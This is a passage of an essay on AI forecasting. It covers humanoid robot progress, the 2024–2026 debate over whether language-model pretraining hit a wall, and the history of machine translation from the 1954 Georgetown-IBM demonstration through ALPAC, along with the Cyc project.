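A fairer test of Brooks's claims is the "humanoid Olympics", a set of events proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson that any eight-year-old could manage. Brooks cited them as tasks beyond current robots. Three months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had opened a self-closing door, turned a key in a lock and washed a greasy frying pan. The robots had two-fingered grippers and no sense of touch, and had learned each task from a few hours of demonstrations. About half of their attempts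 at the events succeeded. Brooks therefore overstated his case when he told a reader that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period." But a robot that fails half the time is not yet worth paying for, so his forecast about profit could still come true.

### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing fast, though estimates of the total differ. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compared one count of 19,100 worldwide, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's figure of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Counterpoint Research (2026), the source of the middle figure, put growth since the same period of 2025 at nearly 300%. Makers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Two Chinese companies,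 Agibot and Unitree, made about three-quarters of the first-half total.

Few of these machines do the work investors have in mind. In the first half of 2026, over 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection. About 19% worked in services such as guiding visitors or staffing automated pharmacies, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, which puts roughly 4,000 robots in factories and warehouses. Their share is rising. In 2025, more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, according to IDC (2026), another market research firm. But Counterpoint Research's earlier *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that manufacturing, logistics and carmaking would make up 72% of installations in 2027, four times their share in early 2026.

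Shipment counts do not measure how many robots work without a remote operator. Scientific American found that most humanoids were still learning from remote operators or in simulators. When the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot in October 2025, it planned to have staff control the robot remotely during chores it did not know. This may be a sensible way to gather data, as it was for driverless taxis, but it also means that a video of a robot loading a dishwasher is weak evidence of what the robot can do by itself.

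Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote in 2023 that robots were much worse than human bodies and that basic tasks remained unsolved after decades of effort. Three years later, their assessment is out of date for running but still largely right for hands. They also thought robots were improving, and that trend has continued.

Brooks also predicted that within 15 years people would use the word "humanoid" for robots with wheels instead of legs, and that prediction is ahead of schedule. Galbot, one of the five largest makers in Counterpoint's count, already sells a wheeled robot with two arms for moving heavy loads. If such machines become profitable, Brooks's critics will probably say that humanoids succeeded, and Brooks, who runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, will say that they copied his.

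### Which obstacles also hold back AI on a computer

| Obstacle | Does it hold back AI that works only on a computer? |
|---|---|
| Shortage of recorded examples | Partly. Text and code are plentiful, but few people record how they do a long office task |
| Practice at real-time speed | Rarely. It matters where results take weeks, as in a sales campaign or a laboratory experiment |
| Errors between simulation and reality | Partly. A program can practise on real software, but simulated customers differ from real ones |
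| Touch and contact | No |
| Computing power on board | No, because the model runs in a data centre |
| Breakage and falls | No |
| Very high reliability | Yes, where a mistake does serious harm before anyone can catch it |

Touch, contact and the lack of recorded movement have delayed robot hands the most. Writing software involves neither touch nor contact, so slow progress on humanoids is poor evidence about AI that works only on a computer. OpenAI's decision to leave robotics for language illustrates this. A lack of examples could hold back both kinds of AI, so it is the obstacle to watch. If AI agents start to stall on long office tasks for this reason, the delays in robotics will have been an early warning.

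A forecaster who defines AGI to include physical work must account for all of these obstacles. On that definition, AGI cannot arrive before robots can do nearly all manual jobs at roughly human cost. This is the same lower-bound argument as the one about cars, applied to manual work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave cheap, good robots a 60% chance on the assumption that the other inventions had already arrived, so a forecaster who doubts those inventions should give robots alone a lower figure.

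AI that works only on a computer could shorten the wait by writing better simulators and designing better hands, but it cannot speed up every physical test. A robot finger that works eight-hour shifts for a year moves for about 2,000 hours, so a test running day and night takes 12 weeks to reproduce that wear. Engineers can test a hundred designs at once, but if all of them break in the eleventh week, testing the next hundred could take another 12 weeks. AI is therefore likely to take on plumbing and nursing noticeably later than most office work.

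## Language models that were said to have hit a wall, 2024–2026

OpenAI gave up robotics partly because text was so much more plentiful than robot data. By late 2024 its researchers were struggling to find enough good text as well. The language models that disappointed their makers that year matter more to forecasts of AGI than self-driving cars or robot hands do, because most of those forecasts relied on the method used to build these models.

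In pretraining, a company trains a large neural network to predict the next token in trillions of words of text. From 2020, companies improved their models mainly by scaling, which meant increasing the size of the network, the amount of text and the computing power together.

### Six weeks of bad news

In November 2024, The Information reported that the basic models behind ChatGPT were improving more slowly and that OpenAI was changing its strategy. OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Orion was not consistently better at programming, according to *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* in The Decoder.

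Days later, Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic had similar trouble. Three people said the next version of Google's Gemini was falling short of the company's expectations. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found it better than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have been, given its size and cost.

These accounts came from unnamed people and included no test scores. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival, told Reuters on the record that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). The remark got a lot of attention because Sutskever had been one of the best-known advocates of scaling. He was also raising the profile of a company that was pursuing a different approach. He did not say that progress would stop, and said that "scaling the right thing matters more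 now than ever."

Seetharaman's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (2024), published in the Wall Street Journal on 20 December, reported that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs for Orion, each costing about half a billion dollars in computing, and that both had fallen short of researchers' hopes. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around the middle of 2024. Executives would decide largely on gut feeling whether the model deserved the name GPT-5, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*.

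### Why each step cost so much more

Researchers measure pretraining by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next, then take the negative natural logarithm. The average over all the tokens is the loss, also called log-perplexity:

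loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a 37% chance would have a loss of 0.99, and one that always gave it a 47% chance would have a loss of 0.76.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss fell as a small power of the computing power used in training, with an exponent of roughly 0.05:

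loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about a tenth, and cutting it by a third takes more than 3,000 times as much. Returns from scaling had always diminished in this way. The gains were worth paying for when a training run cost a few million dollars, but the same percentage gain is harder to justify when the next step costs billions.

Training with more computing power also requires more data. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* describes a 2022 rule of thumb that the amount of text should double each time computing power quadruples, so a hundredfold increase in computing power would require ten times the text. GPT-4 had trained on an estimated 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's researchers felt that the public internet did not hold enough varied, high-quality material for its successor.

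OpenAI hired people to create training data for Orion by writing new code, solving mathematics problems and explaining their work. A thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would produce about a billion tokens in five months. They would need more than 5,000 years to match the amount of text used to train GPT-4.

### The route through reasoning

Developers got around this shortage by having models produce their own training material. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model attempts each problem many times, a computer checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. One problem with a known answer can yield thousands of attempts to train on.

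Models trained this way also learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a company can get better answers by letting the model run for longer. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's first such model, o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds a hand had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Most tasks gain far less from extra time than poker does.

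Scaling up reasoning also took little extra computing at first because companies had devoted so little to it. Suppose reinforcement learning used 1% as much computing as pretraining. Raising it tenfold twice would add about as much computing as one more pretraining run, while raising pretraining tenfold once would add as much as nine. The next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would also add about nine. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, expected companies to return to pretraining once the small increases had run out. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes his post saying that pretraining "isn't dead".

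### GPT-4.5, Behemoth and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5, at first only to subscribers paying $200 a month, because the company was short of computing capacity. Fortune (2025) called it the end of an era and the last model OpenAI would build by the old pretraining method. Sam Altman had made a narrower claim, that it would be OpenAI's last model without built-in step-by-step reasoning.

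OpenAI's launch figures showed how much scaling alone had improved GPT-4.5. On the AIME, a competition exam for strong high-school mathematicians, it scored 36.7%, compared with 9.3% for the earlier GPT-4o. The much smaller reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3%. On a test of fixing real software faults, GPT-4.5 scored 38%, GPT-4o 31% and o3-mini 61%.

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with about two trillion parameters that was still in training, and published some favourable early benchmark scores. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release to the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta had still not released the model when it reorganised its AI work that summer.

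OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to a cool reception. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of scaling, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Many users were angry that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the software that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer had failed on launch day, which made the model seem much less capable.

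These complaints were mostly about the product. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's tests, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, OpenAI's best model in April, and about five minutes for GPT-4. People who had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had already seen most of it in smaller releases.

### What the reports got right

Just over two years after the first reports, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that can be used to check them. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 reached about 0.876, so it improved on GPT-4 by less than half as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5.

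| Claim in late 2024 | Basis at the time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Orion was a smaller step than GPT-4 had been | Unnamed staff | OpenAI's loss figures support it |
| Orion was weak at unfamiliar coding problems | Unnamed staff | GPT-4.5 was only modestly better than GPT-4o at fixing software |
| Claude 3.5 Opus gained too little for its cost | Unnamed staff | Anthropic never released it |
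| Gemini was below Google's expectations | Unnamed staff | Google has published no comparable figures |
| Gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued | Sutskever, by name | Largely true of OpenAI until early 2026, then false |

The unnamed staff were therefore mostly right about their own models. Andrej Karpathy estimated that GPT-4.5's pretraining used roughly ten times the computing power of GPT-4's. The 2020 rule would have predicted that loss would fall by about 10%, but it fell by less than 4%. OpenAI may have caused some of this shortfall itself. The comparison is also rough, because the rule came from far smaller models and different text.

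gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI simply failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In support, gw cites a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that a model code-named Spud represented two years of research coming together in about March 2026.

Brockman's remark fits the timing of the acceleration that followed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year, and that from February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pretraining could not have sped up like this if it had reached its limit. OpenAI had solved its problems with pretraining, as Waymo had solved the problems that made its rivals fail.

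The published figures have weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, so a model trained on more code could score better without being more capable in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons between earlier and later models. Toby Ord worried that the measurement might have produced the shape of the curve, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

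### More capable with the same loss

Models became far more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years later, even though OpenAI's releases over that period, apart from GPT-4.5, had roughly the same loss. Anyone who judged progress by pretraining would have concluded that it had almost stopped. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, showed the gains on 4 December 2026 by comparing OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the numbers.

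| Model | Public release | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 0.90 | 149 |

Extra pretraining raised GPT-4.5's score ten points above GPT-4o's. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added 22 points to o3's score, with almost no change in the loss. Scores for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 in the same way.

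Models had begun improving faster before the first reports of a wall. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. Journalists accurately reported a slowdown in one part of model-building while models as a whole were improving faster.

Pretraining mattered throughout 2024–2026. Raschka explains that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model use that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a task. Pachocki goes further and regards most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. Kaplan gives reinforcement learning more of the credit. The 2026 models are evidence for both views, since they gained from pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

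### FrontierMath and the record to December 2026

In November 2024, when the first reports of a wall appeared, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems written by mathematicians. A computer can check the answer to each, and many would take a specialist hours or days to solve.

| Date | Best or notable score | Model and tester |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Under 2% | Every model available, tested by Epoch AI |
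| December 2024 | About 25% | A preview of o3, tested by OpenAI |
| April 2025 | About 10% | o3 as released, tested by Epoch AI |
| August 2025 | About 25% | GPT-5, tested by Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | 40.3% | GPT-5.2 |
| September 2026 | 94% | Leading models |

The second and third rows show why it matters who runs a test. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to much of it, and the version of o3 it sold used less computing power than the version it had tested. The December 2025 figure comes from Introl's *GPT-5.2* (2026), and the last from the writer Benjamin Todd's October 2026 essay *AI wasn't overhyped*. A year after the first reports, the score had risen at least twentyfold, and within two years the benchmark could measure little further progress.

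Leaked answers can inflate a model's benchmark score, but open problems have no known answers to leak. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that no algorithm can solve a certain kind of logic puzzle much faster than by brute force. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* recounts that the proof came with a computer-checked version. An Anthropic model found the core of its own refutation of the hypothesis without human help. In December OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Pachocki dates the start of groundbreaking mathematics by AI to a model with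 a loss of about 0.76.

Computers can check proofs, so these results are weaker evidence about work such as managing people or judging a research proposal. Pachocki's figures cannot show how quickly models improve at that kind of work.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate covers only Anthropic, but Bloomberg had listed Anthropic in 2024 among the companies seeing diminishing returns.

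### Better algorithms or more chips

Better algorithms had dominated recent gains in AI, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Many people who expected a wall had assumed that progress came from computing power and would slow when chips, electricity or money ran short. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, though the largest may have taken more. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

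Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a model trained with 10^26 used about five times as much. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, which compounds to about 500-fold over three and a half years. If that rate held, better methods had the same effect as a roughly 500-fold increase in computing power, while the actual increase was about fivefold.

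Epoch's estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) depends on outside guesses about how much computing power each model used. Kaplan says such guesses have typically been too high. If so, the models reached their results with less computing power than Epoch assumed, and methods may have improved faster than the estimated sixfold.

Some of the improvements in method came from choosing better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with each year's public recipes and public data from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were far smaller than commercial ones, but the result weakens the argument that pretraining must stop when companies run out of internet text, because companies were getting more from the text they already had by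 filtering and selecting it.

Chips remain important even as algorithms improve, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too, though with a delay.

### What the pessimists had claimed

Marcus had argued since 2022 that scaling laws were observations that might not last. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly called them "empirical regularities" in November 2024, but unlike Marcus, he said he would bet on their continuing.

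Marcus's evidence in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* was that GPT-5 had not appeared after nearly two years, although OpenAI had billions of dollars and every reason to build it. This is a good use of a stalled project, since lack of effort could not explain the failure. The title limits the claim to pure scaling, meaning more data and computing power with no change of method. Marcus was right about that for OpenAI in 2023–2025, and GPT-5's release did not refute it, because GPT-5 relied heavily on reasoning, which was a change of method.

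Marcus also expected that language models would need help from symbolic programs, which work with explicit rules. In July 2025 he argued that models such as o3, which write and run code while they work, had vindicated him. He was partly right, since code and proof-checkers have contributed a great deal, and the checked proofs of 2026 depend on them. But o1 improved mainly because OpenAI trained the same kind of network in a new way, and a reader of Marcus's earlier essays would not have expected that to achieve so much.

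Others went well beyond the evidence. Sparks (2024), writing for Georgetown's law school in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, concluded that the era of explosive growth in AI "may be coming to an end". Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face told Bloomberg that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit", although she also said, correctly, that companies might need different training approaches. The Brussels think tank CFG replied at the time, in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, that pretraining was only one part of building a model. By then o1 had been in public preview for two months, so the sceptics already had evidence that a second way to improve models might exist.

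Piekniewski had made a similar mistake in 2018, when he took the small gains that image networks got from more computing power as a sign of a limit on deep learning. In both cases the evidence came from one way of using the method, judged by one kind of measure.

In late 2024, the slowdown was some evidence that general AI was far off. Suppose a forecaster started at even odds and thought the slowdown 80% likely if general AI was far off and 50% likely if it was near. The probability of "far off" would rise to about 62%. If the forecaster then gave the later rise in FrontierMath scores a 5% chance if general AI was far off and a 40% chance if it was near, that probability would fall to about 17%. Someone who thinks mathematics is a poor guide to other work would choose percentages closer together for FrontierMath and end up nearer 50%.

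Missed dates may also become harder to interpret. In late November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks, citing concern about AI systems improving themselves. Outsiders could easily have taken the late model for another sign that language models had hit a wall if the company had not announced its reason.

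## Machine translation after 1966 and the Cyc project

Language models stalled and recovered within two years, but two older projects stalled for decades. The American government funded machine translation research from the 1950s and largely stopped in the 1960s. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical rules. It never reached its aim. Both projects relied on people entering knowledge by hand, as did IBM's later Watson for Oncology.

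### A demonstration with 250 words

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer in New York that turned Russian sentences into English. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said machines might translate important kinds of text in several languages within five years, perhaps three.

The program had only six rules and a dictionary of 250 words and word endings, as Hutchins (2004) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*. Each dictionary entry had code numbers and at most two English meanings. A rule compared the codes of neighbouring entries to determine which meaning to use and whether to swap the word order. For example, the Russian root "ugl" was translated as "angle" if the ending was "a" and "coal" if it was "ya".

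The sentences included no negatives or questions. The linguists had written many of the codes to fit those particular sentences, so a bigger dictionary would not have turned the program into a general translator. When Georgetown received its first large grant in 1956, its researchers studied the coding scheme for a few months and then abandoned it.

The demonstration succeeded in raising money. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician, thought he had probably been the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation in June 1952. By the end of 1958 the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and was spending about $3 million a year, according to his survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960).

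### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel had become the field's best-known sceptic. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the survey, he asks how a machine would translate "The box was in the pen", the third sentence of a four-sentence story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it.

The word "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have a different word for each. The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a machine could choose between such meanings by looking at enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for readers who already understand the words. Such readers know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not a writing pen, and no dictionary or program gave a machine that knowledge.

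Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could supply the missing knowledge. He said this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". A person who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People work out such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way for a machine to do the same.

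Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how much of a problem a program had solved. A Russian sentence of 20 words might have tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program determines the meaning of 16 words and leaves three possible meanings for each of the other four, 81 possibilities (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) remain. The program has ruled out more than 99% of the translations, but the four remaining words are the hard ones. Bar-Hillel expected the last 20% of the work to take many times as much effort as the first 80%, and he expected that programs would never manage a few percent of it. Karpathy's march of nines is a milder version of this argument, because he thinks each further step is possible.

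Bar-Hillel wanted the field to continue. He thought machines working with human editors could soon be commercially useful, and that researchers were neglecting this approach because they were aiming for full automation.

### What ALPAC found

In 1964 the government agencies funding machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) describes a test in which people read different English versions of the same Russian documents. The table compares readers of machine translations with readers of ordinary human translations.

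| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, straight from the machine | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, after human editing | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, straight from the machine | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, after human editing | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Editing improved the output but removed the savings. The Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation, not counting equipment, and $33 for human translation by outside contractors. A government service that hired freelance translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words. The service promised 50 pages in 15 days, while the Air Force's machine system took 109 days on average to deliver a document.

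The evidence on quality was less clear. Seven editors ranked five translations from the freelance service and five from the Air Force. The service scored 2,350 points and the Air Force 1,500, but the difference was not statistically significant in the committee's own test. The Air Force's five included a rough draft by a human translator, which came last. The other four, all edited machine translations, averaged 355 points each, compared with 470 for the freelance service.

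The committee also thought the government had little need for a translating machine. The freelance service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on all its translation, so even a free, perfect machine could not have saved more than that. ALPAC put research spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks the true figure for American machine translation research was nearer $12–13 million, because ALPAC's total included items such as computer equipment.

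ALPAC recommended funding research on language and computers as a science, and Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for it. The committee also recommended developing tools to help human translators. In a German military experiment, translators took 66% longer on average without a computer-made glossary of the technical terms in their text, and those who had the glossary made a third fewer errors.

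The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" that was fully automatic, but it did not call the goal impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, though nobody could guess when.

The public took away a harsher message. According to Hutchins, an interest in machine translation was almost shameful for years afterwards. *Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001) states that American research virtually ended for more than a decade, although the University of Texas kept its project going until 1975. Some of the decline had come earlier, since Georgetown had received no money after 1963. Kay (1973) wrote that probably no other scientific enterprise had spent so much on so many projects "that promised so little".

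Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and that the results did not justify the spending. He faults ALPAC for considering only what American officials and scientists needed from Russian texts. Europe and Japan had other needs, and research continued there. One of the four systems whose clumsy output ALPAC printed was probably a forerunner of Systran, which the European Commission adopted in 1976.

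### Learning from translated text

The systems of the 1970s and 1980s still used hand-written rules and did best on narrow tasks. From 1977 a Canadian system translated weather forecasts from English into French, a task that needs only a small vocabulary and a few kinds of sentence.

Around 1990 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM tried something different. They had the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament in English and French, and they let a program learn from the matching sentences. To translate a French sentence F, the program looked for the English sentence E with the highest score:

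score of E = P(E) × P(F | E)

P(E) is the probability that someone would write E, which the program estimated from English text. P(F | E) is the probability that E would be translated into French as F, which it estimated from the paired sentences. Nobody gave the program any rules of French grammar. In an early test with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, 48% of its translations of 73 new sentences were acceptable.

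Weaver had suggested statistical methods in 1949, but the computers of his time were far too slow, and hardly any translated text was machine-readable. IBM's researchers estimated that computers had become about 100,000 times faster since then.

Google began offering free statistical translation in 2006, and ten years later the service had more than 500 million users. In September 2016 Google announced a neural network that translated whole sentences instead of one phrase at a time. Human raters found that the network made about 60% fewer errors than Google's earlier system on simple sentences in several major language pairs.

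In 2018 Microsoft researchers said they had matched human translators on Chinese news. That year Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated part of the evaluation, using professional translators as raters. The professionals rated the human translations clearly higher when they saw whole documents, which include context such as the sentence in Bar-Hillel's example that says little John was looking for his toy box.

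### The WMT tests of 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare translation systems each year at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). By 2024 general-purpose language models were among the best entries, and the organisers subtitled their report "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet" (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

For the 2025 WMT general translation task, the organisers deliberately chose harder texts and gave the systems whole documents. Professional annotators then marked the errors (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In the report's subtitle, the organisers called for an end to easy tests.

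An earlier ranking that year used only automatic scoring, and a model from the Chinese company Tencent came first in 30 of 31 language pairs. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that automatic scores may favour systems that produce several translations and use a scoring program to pick one. When people judged the results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, did best overall.

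For the 2026 round, WMT (2026) planned to have people assess every system except obviously bad ones. The organisers were considering tests of whether a system keeps to a formal tone, follows a glossary, preserves the layout of a web page and reproduces slang or a drawn-out "yuhuuuuuu". ALPAC examined systems that left some Russian words untranslated and offered several English words for others. WMT's organisers now have to search for texts that are hard enough, so they are no longer testing whether machines can produce useful translations, at least in the major languages.

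### How much of Bar-Hillel's argument survived

Bar-Hillel's forecast was wrong. He had said that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out which sense of "pen" was meant in the story, and that high-quality automatic translation was unattainable altogether. Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts, but it now does for many kinds of text and pairs of languages.

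However, he was largely right that a machine would need knowledge of the world. A system that counts short phrases cannot compare the sizes of boxes and pens, and will tend to choose the more common meaning of "pen". Language models choose correctly because they have learned a great deal about the world from text. This knowledge is something like the encyclopedia he thought impossible, but nobody had to compile it.

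A sceptic could answer that the models have only learned which words tend to appear together, such as "toy" and "playpen". In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque designed a test that is harder to pass that way. In one question, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program must say what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. By 2019 the best language models got about 90% of such questions right, which is good evidence that they can use facts about size, whatever form those facts take inside the network.

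Bar-Hillel also wrote in 1960 that he did not believe machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever consistently translate well. This has held up much better than his forecast, since IBM's 1990 program and the systems that followed it learned from examples. He expected little from the statistics of his day, though, and warned that translations based on frequencies would read so smoothly that readers would miss the errors, a complaint that users of neural translation also make.

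### Cyc

Lenat began Cyc at a research consortium that American technology companies had set up in Austin, Texas. Expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, were fashionable then, but they failed outside their subject. Lenat's example was a skin disease program that would diagnose a rusty car with measles. He thought such programs needed the everyday knowledge that specialists take for granted, and that people would have to write it down.

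A rule that could settle Bar-Hillel's example might look like this:

if x is inside y, then x is smaller than y

Even a rule as simple as "an object cannot fit inside a smaller one" needs exceptions, since a folded tent fits into a bag much smaller than the pitched tent. Facts from different settings can also contradict one another. For example, vampires exist in *Dracula* but not in a hospital. Lenat's team therefore divided Cyc into thousands of contexts, each with its own assumptions, and the program had to work out which contexts applied.

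Lenat planned to spend about ten years entering knowledge by hand, until Cyc knew enough to learn mostly by reading. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work.

| | Lenat's estimate, 1986 | Yuxi Liu's estimate of the total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and facts | 250,000 | About 30 million |
| Person-years | 350 | About 2,000 |
| Money | | About $200 million |

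The team therefore used nearly six times the planned labour and entered about 120 times as much material as planned. The later count includes many simple facts, so the number of rules exceeded the plan by a smaller factor. When Lenat died in 2023, Cyc still could not learn mainly by reading.

Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, found customers. At the Cleveland Clinic, researchers could type a question in English about groups of heart patients, and Cyc helped turn it into a precise database search. American defence and intelligence agencies paid for other work, and Cycorp also built a mathematics tutor for schoolchildren. Each product applied part of Cyc's knowledge to one field, and staff had to add whatever else that field needed, which Lenat had intended Cyc to make easy.

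Outsiders had few chances to test Cyc. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, took a long list of simple questions to a demonstration in 1994 and found that Cyc could answer few of those he tried. In a contest organised by Paul Allen's company Vulcan, three teams encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, at roughly $10,000 a page, and their systems were then tested on new exam questions. Cycorp's system scored lowest. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos later called Cyc a catastrophic failure, partly because it could not learn by itself and always needed more facts.

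Cyc's defenders can fairly say that $200 million over 40 years is not much. It paid for an average of only about 50 people and is less than half the cost of one of OpenAI's training runs for Orion. In 2023 Lenat and Gary Marcus also argued that Cyc, unlike language models, could reason through long chains of steps and show each one, so a person could find the faulty assumption behind a wrong answer. They proposed combining the two, with Cyc checking what a language model wrote. The computer-checked mathematical proofs of 2026 show that strict logic can be very useful to AI, although proofs start from agreed definitions, which common sense lacks.

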